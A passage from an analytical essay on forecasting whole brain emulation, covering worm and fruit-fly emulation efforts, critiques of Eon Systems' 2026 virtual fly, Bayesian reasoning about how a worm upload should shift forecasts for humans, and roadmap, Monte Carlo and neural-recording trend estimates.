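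Kaufman objected to calling any of these models an upload because their connection strengths were fixed, so they couldn't learn, and because those strengths didn't come from any individual worm. The original wiring diagram didn't come from a single worm either; White and colleagues had pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. This may matter more than it seemed to at the time, because Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age.

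### Measuring the signals directly

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the biggest advance since then with the measurements in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They held each genetically engineered worm still for up to 40 minutes, activated one neuron with light every 30 seconds, and filmed the others. Using 113 worms, they tested about two-thirds of all possible pairs of neurons in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

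Randi and colleagues then checked how well the wiring diagram could have predicted the results. Their model took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more than others. Across all pairs, however, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair.

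When Randi and colleagues chose the connection strengths and signs that best fit their measurements, while allowing no connections beyond those in the wiring diagram, agreement improved but was still poor. Agreement was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals outside their synapses. One neuron, called RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In the mutants, the three types of neuron they examined closely responded weakly or not at all.

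Some of the disagreement could come from the model's assumptions about timing, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. The engineered worms were also unhealthy and crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less. But the measurements conflict with the wiring diagram even without a model, because many directly connected neurons showed no sign of passing a signal.

Given the atlas, the worm looks harder to emulate than one would expect of an animal with 302 neurons, and it may also be unusual. Randi and colleagues note that chemicals spreading between cells may work especially well in such a small animal, and that larger brains might limit their speed and reach. This could help explain why wiring predicted the fly's feeding and grooming circuits so much better. It also supports Hayworth's suspicion that a piece of mammalian brain might be easier to emulate than the worm.

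For Kaufman's test, the main limitation of the atlas is that it combines data from 113 animals. The response of a pair of neurons often varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign. Some of that variation may reflect what each worm had learned, but averaging would erase it. One session would also be too short to map a single worm this way, because forty minutes allows 80 activations and the head has 188 neurons.

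Newer models use such measurements but remain generic. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 136 detailed neurons, 96 muscles and a body that sends feedback to the brain. It can zigzag toward a chemical. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the modelers checked five of its neurons against electrical recordings, filled in the others by analogy, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. BAAIWorm does not meet even the minimal standard, because it has fewer than half of the worm's neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) produces its own version of the atlas by activating simulated neurons one at a time, but only for a core set of neurons involved in crawling forward and backward.

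The most ambitious proposals call for much more data. The Asterisk essay recommends imaging the brain activity of thousands of worms and using machine learning to find equations for every neuron and connection. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that researchers should also run several kinds of experiment on the same worm. They would activate its neurons and record the responses while it was alive, then map its wiring and molecules after it died. Existing datasets come from different worms, so it is hard to learn how a connection's appearance relates to its effect. This plan is closer to what Kaufman's test needs, because if researchers could learn that relationship from some worms, they could try to infer the strengths of a trained worm's connections from a scan alone.

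### The fly announced in March 2026

On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, claimed far more than any worm project had achieved. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he called the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" and said its behavior was 91% accurate. A video showed the fly walking toward food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating.

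Two days later the company explained the method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When virtual dust lands on the antennae or a leg touches sugar, the software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then converts the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body, into instructions such as "turn" or "groom." Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, carry out the movements. The body's new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

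Eon Systems acknowledged that its team used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Visual signals entered the brain model but had little effect on what the fly did, and hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. The company also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behavior.

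The 91% figure matches the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues' model got right in 2024, when it had no body. Eon's technical post includes no separate measurement of how accurately the virtual fly behaves, so Andregg was most likely reusing the earlier result. If so, the figure does not mean the virtual fly does 91% of what a fly does.

Zeleznikow-Johnston objected that the virtual body produced most of the behavior that impressed viewers. In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk would have produced a very similar video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. If so,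 the video can't show whether the brain model was choosing between actions.

The brain model deserves more credit than the video. It comes close to being a minimal brain emulation, with about 140,000 neurons, a real connectome and simulated nerve impulses. Its main shortfall is that Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties regardless of cell type, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Unlike the old worm models, it uses the wiring of one individual, a female fly. But nobody tested what that fly had learned before slicing up its brain, so there is nothing to compare the model's memories with. The model also can't form new memories.

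Andregg told The Verge that uploading has different levels. This is a reasonable way to describe progress, and some intermediate milestones could be useful to forecasters. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that if a brain model based on real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues' model was already one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. But forecasters can use the levels only if each has its own test, and in March Eon was still drafting a framework for specifying the levels.

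### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Researchers can make a virtual fly move convincingly without using a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained to mimic real flies. Brunton, Abe and colleagues even connected a fly's body to a worm's connectome in *The digital sphinx*, published in eLife in August 2026.

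The simulated fly had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, ignoring what each neuron does in a real worm. The signals spread through the worm's network to its 140 motor neurons. A second, artificial network then converted the motor neurons' activity into forces on the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained only this second network, by rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

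The resulting fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly's leg muscles alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the network that controlled the legs. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

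The experiment rules out realistic walking as evidence for either brain, but it doesn't prove that the brain model in Eon's fly was useless. Eon relied on descending neurons that biologists had already linked to turning, walking and grooming, while Brunton and colleagues deliberately made their connections meaningless. A better test of Eon's fly would be to scramble the connectome, leave everything else alone, and see whether the fly still grooms when dusty and feeds when it finds sugar. Eon's post reports no such comparison.

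### The September demonstrations

The male fly connectome led to another wave of claims in September 2026. Because it includes the nerve cord, modelers can trace commands much closer to the muscles than Eon could. Within days, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency.

Mineault, a neuroscientist who looked for the code behind these demonstrations, found that most did not show a complete loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly acknowledged that it had been trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others. The fly also made little use of what it saw. Other creators put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, much as in the digital sphinx, or adjusted its connections until the fly performed well. In such cases the fly's real wiring explains little of the result.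 Mineault was glad to see the public playing with the data, but said that nobody had uploaded a fly.

### Whether anything passes

As of December 2026, no known model of a worm or fly passes Kaufman's test. None of the projects described here reports attempting the first half, in which researchers train animals, scan them and check whether models built from the scans show the learned behavior. A commenter on Kaufman's post named two obstacles: researchers couldn't read connection strengths from real worms and didn't understand how those strengths change. Randi and colleagues have partly overcome the first by measuring the effects of connections in living worms. Nobody can yet read connection strengths from a preserved worm, and the models still lack a tested account of how worms learn.

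A looser standard may be met much sooner. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. It identifies better experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main need. But a fly model could meet the report's minimal definition without preserving anything a particular fly had learned. Two forecasters who expect the same research progress over the next ten years could therefore give very different dates for the first uploaded fly because they apply different standards.

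## How far a nematode upload should move a forecast for humans

In 2011 a LessWrong commenter called Pfft argued that Kaufman's estimate must be very uncertain because it was so sensitive to small changes. Nobody had uploaded a worm, but Pfft thought someone might in a decade or two, and found it odd that learning of an upload could move a forecast for humans by several centuries. If Kaufman had surveyed the field ten years later, there might have been an uploaded worm to report, which would have shortened the estimate by centuries.

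Pfft was right about the uncertainty, but a worm upload would hardly have shortened Kaufman's estimate, because Kaufman had already assumed one in about 2021 in the arithmetic posted in reply. If the upload had arrived on time, the worm would have taken the expected 35 years, and a human upload, at ten times as long, would still have been about 350 years away. The estimate ran to centuries because Kaufman guessed that a human needs a hundred times as much discovery as a worm, and one worm upload could not test that guess.

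Pfft's premise better fits a forecaster who thinks that whoever can emulate a worm has solved most of the problem. That forecaster's date should move a long way after a worm upload, even if only ten years have passed, because the upload is strong evidence. A doctor may likewise revise an estimate of a patient's life expectancy by decades after a biopsy, but a doctor who knows that a biopsy is coming should give a wide range beforehand.

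Pfft's objection succeeds here. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, after the next decade's evidence, the expected wait is equally likely to be 100 or 400 years. The expected wait today is then 250 years, with a standard deviation of at least 150 years, even if the later estimate turns out to be exact. A forecaster who thinks a worm upload might move the date by centuries therefore can't give a narrow range today.

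### Evidence the forecaster already expects

A forecast may jump when surprising evidence arrives, but it should not move just because the forecaster expects good news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, named this rule in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be the hypothesis and E the evidence. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

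Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 40% chance that someone will upload a worm by 2036. The forecaster would put the chance of human emulation by 2100 at 35% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their current probability of human emulation by then must be 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%, or 20%. A worm upload would raise it by 15 percentage points and the absence of one would lower it by 10, but these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

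The same numbers imply a 70% chance of a worm upload by 2036 if humans will be emulated by 2100 and a 32.5% chance if they won't, a ratio of about two to one. The forecaster may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is plausible than to judge the 35% directly.

A forecaster who is nearly sure that a worm upload will happen should raise their forecast for humans only slightly when it does. If they give the worm upload a 90% chance, and its absence would cut their human forecast from 20% to 2%, then its arrival can raise that forecast only to 22%. The MIT researcher Dalrymple was in roughly this position. According to *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, he expected to finish the worm in two or three years and would have been extremely surprised to find the problem still open in 2020. His forecast for humans should therefore have risen only slightly if he succeeded but fallen sharply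 if he failed.

How much the missed nematode prediction should change a forecast for humans depends on why it was missed. Asterisk reports that Dalrymple abandoned his project in 2012, only a year after making the prediction. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion, he cautioned that it was hard to tell which factors had held the work back, but his best explanation concerned what makes a project worth an academic's full-time effort. A project that stops for such reasons is weaker evidence of how hard brains are to emulate than one that fails after a decade of well-funded work.

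To allow for this in the example, suppose the 60% chance of no worm upload consists of a 20% chance that a well-funded team tries and fails and a 40% chance that nobody makes a serious attempt. The forecaster might then give human emulation by 2100 a 4% chance in the first case and 13% in the second. The weighted average is still 10%, so today's forecast doesn't change, but the forecaster now has a reason to find out how hard anyone tried.

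The continued absence of a worm upload should also lower the human forecast, but gradually. If a worm upload that hasn't happened yet is equally likely in each year until 2036, its chance is about 5% a year. The human forecast should then fall by about one percentage point for each year without an upload. A forecaster who raises the forecast after a worm upload but doesn't lower it in the years without one will be too optimistic on average.

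### Why the median date moves so much

The same example looks far more dramatic in terms of median dates. Calculating medians requires an assumption about what happens after 2100. We assume that nobody emulates a human before 2036, and that afterwards the chance of emulation arriving is the same every year until it does. That yearly chance depends on whether there was a worm upload, and we set it to match the 35% and the 10%.

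| | Human emulation by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 2263 |
| Worm uploaded by 2036 | 35% | 2139 |
| No worm by 2036 | 10% | 2457 |

A worm upload moves the median forecast for human emulation 124 years earlier, and the absence of one moves it 194 years later. In both cases, human emulation this century remains possible but not likely.

The median moves so far because the forecaster's curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%. Around 2263, the cumulative probability rises by only one percentage point every eight years, so a modest change in probability shifts the median by decades. Sandberg's 2014 curve rises from 25% in 2047 to 50% in 2059, or about one point every half year, so the same evidence would barely change its median.

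The conservation rule also doesn't apply to medians. The average of the two possible later medians, weighted by their probabilities, is 2330, 67 years later than today's median. The forecaster can therefore rationally expect the median to move later on average, even though the expected change in the probability for 2100 is zero. Someone who tracked only the medians might mistake this for a bias.

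A more practical reason to prefer the probability for 2100 is that the medians in the table depend on the yearly chance of success staying constant for centuries, which no experiment on a worm could confirm. A different assumption about the years after 2100 would change every median but not the probabilities for 2100 in the first column.

### What a worm upload would show about larger brains

How much a worm upload should move a forecast for humans depends on what has made uploading hard. Orthonormal, the commenter who challenged Kaufman's difficulty ratio, thought the obstacle was the complexity of single cells. The worm has a tiny fraction of a mammal's neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the receiving side of its synapses has about half as many proteins as a mammal's. Its genome also encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use as signals, and as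 of 2025 no simulation of the worm accounted for them. If cells are the main obstacle, a team that can model a worm already has most of what it needs to model a fly, whose connectome has been mapped. A fly upload should then follow within a few years, and a mouse upload perhaps a decade or two later, once someone has mapped the mouse's brain.

Kaufman's reasons instead concern scale, access to living neurons, and plasticity. Flies, for example, pose an access problem that worms did not, and nothing learned from worms would have solved it. Flies breathe through air-filled tubes that scatter and distort light. Two-photon microscopes can image 0.6 to 0.8 mm deep in a mouse's brain, but through a fly's intact outer shell they often work poorly beyond about 0.1 mm. To image deeper, researchers have surgically removed the shell and some of the tubes.

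Kaufman's numbers can give a rough idea of the gaps between uploads on this view. If difficulty grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, and a human is 100 times as hard to upload as a worm, then a fly is about 4 times as hard as a worm and a mouse about 19 times. With Kaufman's 35 years for the worm and a tenfold speed-up afterwards, a fly upload would come about 11 years after the worm, a mouse 50 years after the fly, and a human 285 years after the mouse. Even a forecaster who expects a human upload to take centuries should therefore expect a fly upload fairly soon after a worm.

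Dalrymple compared the worm and the human to the Moon and Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The comparison is about right in scale, since Alpha Centauri is roughly 100 million times as far away as the Moon, and a human has 285 million times as many neurons as a worm. A spacecraft that took three days to reach the Moon would need almost 900,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and sending more spacecraft would not shorten the trip. The comparison fits brain mapping poorly, because extra microscopes can share the work, but it fits recording a living human brain better.

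Another possibility is that the worm is unusual. Zanichelli and colleagues list its graded signals and its heavy use of signaling outside the synapses as reasons results from the worm may not carry over to other species. If these traits are what has held up worm emulation, a fly or a piece of mammalian brain might be emulated first.

| Main obstacle | Worm to fly | Fly to mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | A few years | One or two decades, mostly for mapping |
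| Scale, access and plasticity | About 11 years | About 50 years |
| The worm's own peculiarities | Fly may come first | The worm's date is little help |

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and emulation, though not all of them answered every question. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The 20 years from worm to mouse are closer to what the cell view predicts, while the 60 years from mouse to human are long enough to allow for serious problems of scale.

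These intervals are rough because respondents had to choose from a list that ended with 2095, 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never." Someone who agreed with Kaufman's estimate of 350 years had no suitable answer. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many neuroscientists expect human emulation to take about a century, but it could not have shown how many expect it to take several centuries.

We can now see where the forecaster's 35% and 10% might come from. Suppose the forecaster considers only the cell view and the scale view, and thinks each is equally likely to be true:

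| | Cells are the main obstacle | Scale, access and plasticity are |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm upload by 2036 | 30% | 50% |
| Human by 2100 if there is a worm by 2036 | 80% | 8% |
| Human by 2100 if there isn't | 15% | 3% |

These numbers reproduce the earlier example exactly. A worm upload is more likely if the scale view is right, because that view treats the worm as the easy case. Success would therefore raise the probability of the scale view from 50% to 62.5%. Although the scale view is the more pessimistic one about humans, the overall chance of human emulation by 2100 would still rise from 20% to 35%.

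A fly upload would then be worth watching for. Suppose the chance of one within five years of the worm is 60% if cells are the main obstacle and 10% if scale is, and that the fly's timing matters only as evidence of which view is right. The chance of human emulation by 2100 then rises from 35% to 64% if the fly is uploaded in time, and falls to 23% if it isn't. In this example, the forecaster would learn more about humans from the fly than from the worm.

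### A whole worm or a piece of mammal

Hayworth thought a mapped piece of mammalian brain might be easier to emulate than a worm, which bears on the choice of a worm as the test. Researchers could already tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their appearance in parts of the retina, and he expected them to learn to do so in other tissue once they routinely scanned tissue whose activity they had recorded. He also passed on a warning from David Hall, who helped produce the worm's connectome data, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm with the data then available.

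Larson replied that a simulation is useful before the data are complete because it shows what is missing. Modelers knew they lacked the signs of the worm's synapses, so they could put in provisional values and correct them later. He worried more about gaps that nobody had noticed, and expected fewer of them in the worm because biologists had studied it thoroughly. His point that a mammalian system's inputs and outputs are hard to control is a strong objection for a block of cortex, which exchanges signals with the rest of the brain in every direction. It is weaker for the retina, where the input is light and the output leaves through the optic nerve.

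Larson's arguments mostly show that the worm is the easier animal to study, but a forecaster needs to know which result would reveal more about humans, and on that question Hayworth has the better case. A human upload will probably depend on inferring what cells do from preserved tissue. A piece of retina or cortex can test such inferences directly on mammalian neurons, though it can't show whether a complete brain, connected to a body, behaves and learns like the original.

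The method behind a worm upload therefore matters as much as the upload. Dalrymple planned to disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record the effects, which nobody could do to a person. If a team uploaded a trained worm that way, the human forecast should rise only a little. An upload from a preserved worm, using rules learned from other worms, would be much better evidence for human emulation.

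Neuroscientists seem to think that recordings from the animal being emulated matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them how likely it was that an emulation made from an animal's preserved brain could in theory reproduce its long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if the only recordings came from other members of the species, and 62% with recordings from the same animal.

A team could probably learn a lot about vertebrate neurons from a larval zebrafish and still have trouble showing that it had uploaded a particular fish. The zebrafish's neurons fire spikes as a mammal's do, and researchers can image nearly all of its brain while it is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues mention an early simulation, based on partial wiring data, that accurately predicted activity in a circuit controlling the eyes. But researchers usually make whole-brain recordings when the fish is five or six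 days old, when it forms few memories and shows little individuality.

### A worm upload in 2042

In the 2021 discussion, a participant asked whether Kaufman would still feel safe saying that human emulation would not happen before 2100 if someone demonstrated convincing worm emulations in 2042, 58 years earlier. Kaufman took this to mean emulated worms that kept behavior they had learned in life, and said yes, because the problems are far larger for humans and because emulating the worm would have taken so long.

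Kaufman counted a success as bad news because he was comparing it with an earlier expectation. Suppose that in 2011 a forecaster gives human emulation by 2100 a 20% chance and expects a worm upload within ten years. By 2041 no worm has been uploaded, and the forecaster has lowered the chance to 6%. A worm upload in 2042 might then double it to 12%, which is still below the original 20% because the upload came much later than expected.

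Kaufman's answer is also much more cautious than the original formula. Counting from the first attempts at simulation in the late 1990s, the worm would have taken about 46 years, and the formula would put human emulation some 455 years after it. Kaufman claimed only that the gap would be at least 58 years. That would be wrong only if the work remaining after the worm took no more than about a quarter longer than the worm did. The survey's medians, 2045 for the worm and 80 years later for the human, are consistent with Kaufman's claim.

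The weak point is the inference from slow progress on a worm upload to slow progress on a human one. It holds if progress on the worm shows how fast people solve problems of this kind. If the worm upload was late because few people worked on it, or because it needed an advance in cell biology that helps with every brain, its lateness is weak evidence about how long later uploads will take. The participant gave nuclear weapons as an example. A forecaster in 1900 might have confidently ruled out nuclear fission for the rest of the century. Physicists produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded 31 months later.

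### A worm upload followed by a stall

Another commenter, Risto Saarelma, thought that a worm upload followed by a stall would be more worrying than no worm upload at all. Fusion stalled in this way. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but decades of work on fusion power followed without a plant that sold electricity. The test had already produced fusion on a large scale, so the remaining difficulty had to be controlling it cheaply.

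A stall after the worm would be informative in the same way. As long as nobody has uploaded a worm, one advance in cell biology might still make it possible to upload every larger brain. In the example above, the cell view still has a probability of 58% if there is no worm by 2036. Suppose instead that the worm arrives in 2036 but no fly follows for twenty years, and that the chance of a fly in each five-year period stays at 60% on the cell view and 10% on the scale view. The probability of the cell view then falls to about 2%, and the chance of human emulation by 2100 falls to just under 10%, before subtracting anything for the twenty years lost.

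That is about where the forecast would have stood in 2036 without a worm upload. Whether it is worse than having no worm upload in 2056 depends on how much a late breakthrough in cell biology could still achieve in the 44 years left. Saarelma's worry is most convincing if the worm upload brings in the extra researchers that Kaufman expected. Neglect partly explains the lack of a worm upload so far, but it would be a much weaker explanation for twenty years without a fly upload if thousands of people had been working on one.

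## Estimates built from roadmaps and technology trends

A forecaster who doubts that the worm is a good guide to the human brain can instead list the components a human emulation requires, measure progress on each, and estimate when each will be ready. If researchers can work on the components in parallel, the forecaster takes the latest date, because emulation needs all of them. If work on one component can't begin until another is finished, the forecaster adds up the time each one takes.

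A forecast based on when the last required technology arrives can be much later than the forecasts for the individual technologies. Suppose a project needs three technologies, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5% if they progress independently, but 50% if they always arrive together. The forecaster therefore also has to judge how closely their progress is linked.

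### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. They divide emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. To translate the scan, software has to correct distorted images, trace each cell, find the synapses, identify the cell types, and estimate numbers such as the strength of each connection.

How much work emulation takes depends on the level of detail, and the roadmap lists eleven levels. At level 4, each neuron is a unit that fires impulses. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each. Levels 6 to 9 add chemicals and proteins, level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum effects. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two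 were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

For emulation at the level of electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. Multiplying these figures gives a computing demand of 10^22 operations per second.

Later simulations of small pieces of cortex suggest this is about right. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to safer AI, models with 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons take about 500 hours on one processor core to simulate one second. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take three to five trillion cores. If each core performs ten billion operations per second, the total is several times 10^22 operations per second. The survey also mentions methods that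 could run such models about 100 times faster, so the computing power needed could be much lower.

Sandberg and Bostrom converted computing demands into dates by extending two trends in the computing power that a dollar buys, which had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The table gives the first year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain.

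| Level of detail | Operations per second | Ordinary-computer trend | Supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

A roadmap can therefore also produce an estimate of centuries. A forecaster in 2008 who followed the slower trend and thought an emulation must track every molecule would have expected to wait 193 years for the computer alone.

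A billion-dollar project would have enough computing about 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. The slower trend implied that a billion dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second in about 2023, and the faster one implied 2008. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The slower trend has clearly been more accurate. It implies that a billion-dollar machine could run an electrophysiological model in about 2049, which only just fits Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if such models are enough.

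That conclusion is only about when the computers will exist. The roadmap gives dates for memory and processing power but none for translating a scan into a model, and Sandberg and Bostrom explain why such dates are hard to give. Businesses pay for faster computers whatever happens in neuroscience, so that trend is fairly easy to extend. Microscopy and image processing depend on research funding. Software that can estimate a neuron's properties from its image is the hardest to forecast, because hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs it and so few people work on it.

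Kaufman did the opposite, estimating when scientists would discover how neurons work and leaving out computing. The two methods cover different parts of the same project, so a forecaster needs both to find the later of the two dates.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later said that those involved largely agreed the document was not a roadmap. In Muehlhauser's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complained that it concentrated on collecting structural data and did not address system identification, or working out what a component does from the signals that enter and leave it. This is a little harsh, since the roadmap lists parameter estimation as a component and deducing function from scans as a milestone. But it gives no way to tell how far away that milestone is.

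Koene's forecast for the fruit fly shows how delays add up when one step must follow another. He thought someone could propose a realistic fly project in five to seven years, and that the project would then take eight to ten. He expected the first draft of a fly emulation in 15 to 17 years at the earliest, between 2029 and 2031. This forecast depended on methods for recording brain activity improving as fast over the next five years as methods for mapping wiring had over the previous five.

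### Sandberg's 2014 model

The Monte Carlo model that Sandberg published in 2014 turns these ideas into a probability distribution. Each of its 100,000 runs goes through these steps, drawing the uncertain quantities at random:

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centered near detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. This sets the computing demand.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
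3. Draw a future for computing prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. On such a curve, computing gets cheaper exponentially at first but eventually levels off.
4. Find the year in which the budget buys enough computing.
5. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on brain-scale scanning and interpretation begins.
6. Draw the time that scanning takes from then on, centered on 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
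7. Draw the time that neuroscientists take to learn how to turn scans into working models, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
8. Take the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience.

Among the runs that succeed, a quarter do so by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. Computing arrives last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

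The 2064 date comes from version 1.2 of this 2014 paper, though people sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap. The median of 2059 quoted on Overcoming Bias comes from an earlier version, which used the economist William Nordhaus's data on computing instead of a newer set by Koh and Magee.

The components in the model are only loosely linked. Scanning and neuroscience share a starting year, so a late start delays both. Sandberg suggests that a better model might include feedback between them, since good scans would probably speed up neuroscience and vice versa. If the typical wait for each component stayed the same, a closer link would make the last component ready sooner on average, because one component would less often lag behind the others.

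The finding that computing usually causes the delay depends on the level of detail drawn in the first step. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations per second, or about 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons. That is at least ten thousand times less than the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, so Schons sees the shortage of biological data as the main obstacle. Operations per second may also be the wrong measure because, according to Schons, the chips in a large brain simulation spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.

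The advance signs a forecaster would see depend on which component comes last. If it is computing, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals years before they can afford the computing power to emulate a human. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg expects that a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. In that case, the long wait for a worm upload would not be surprising.

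Sandberg says the model is in many ways just a combination of his own guesses. His guess about neuroscience is the least certain, because he doubts that anyone can predict how long an open-ended problem will take before learning what kind of problem it is. A spread of 30 years practically rules out the 250 years that Kaufman allowed for discovery. With Kaufman's figure in step 7, neuroscience would finish last in nearly every run, and the model would give roughly Kaufman's date. Its median of 2064 is therefore not independent evidence against an estimate of centuries.

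### Dates that assume success

The median of 2064 leaves out the 20% of runs in which computing levels off before anyone can afford a human emulation. If every run is counted, the chance of success by 2064 is 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2072, when 62.5% of the successful runs have produced an emulation.

The difference is much larger with Nordhaus's data. The successful runs finish earlier, with a median of 2059, but 51% of all runs fail, so the full set of runs has no median date. The more pessimistic data give an earlier median for the successful runs because the most demanding runs, which would have finished late, never finish and are left out of that median.

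| Assumption about computing | Runs that succeed | Median among successful runs | Median among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 80% | 2064 | about 2072 |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 49% | 2059 | none |
| Exponential growth without a limit | all, eventually | 2115 | 2115 |

The S-curve implies that computing costs will soon stop falling forever, and the model assumes that budgets will never grow. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, found this wildly implausible. The last row shows the result when Sandberg used a pure exponential instead. Computing always became cheap enough eventually, but the median moved to 2115 because the exponential followed the slower average pace of computing's whole history, while the S-curves reflected the faster progress after 2000. Removing the limit on computing therefore made eventual success more likely but also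 later, at least with this curve.

All three rows also assume that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn scans into working models. Sandberg says that nobody can estimate the probability of this, but anyone who wants an unconditional date must assign one. A forecaster who chooses 70%, and otherwise accepts the first row, should give human emulation a 0.7 × 40%, or 28%, chance by 2064 and still only a 42% chance by 2080. Anyone who quotes 2064 as the date by which emulation has an even chance is ignoring both ways it could fail.

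### How a recording trend gives 220 years

The best-known trend in neuroscience leads to a much later date. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and plotted how many neurons researchers had recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, as Musacchio (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*.

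If a quantity doubles every d years, growing from N to M takes d × log₂(M/N) years. Going from 100 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain takes 29.7 doublings, or 220 years at 7.4 years per doubling. Yongjia's *A "Moore's law" in neural recording*, a blog post from Delft University of Technology, also gives 220 years. Counting from 2011, the trend would reach 86 billion neurons in 2231.

Starting from 500 neurons instead of 100 would shorten the estimate by only 17 years. The doubling time matters far more, since each year added to it lengthens the estimate by 30 years.

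Estimates of the doubling time vary. Stevenson later revised his to six years. The neuroscience blog post *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) refitted the electrode data with a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings, and got 4.5 years. A curve on which the doubling time shortens as progress speeds up gave a current value of 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got values from 4.5 to 5.6 years.

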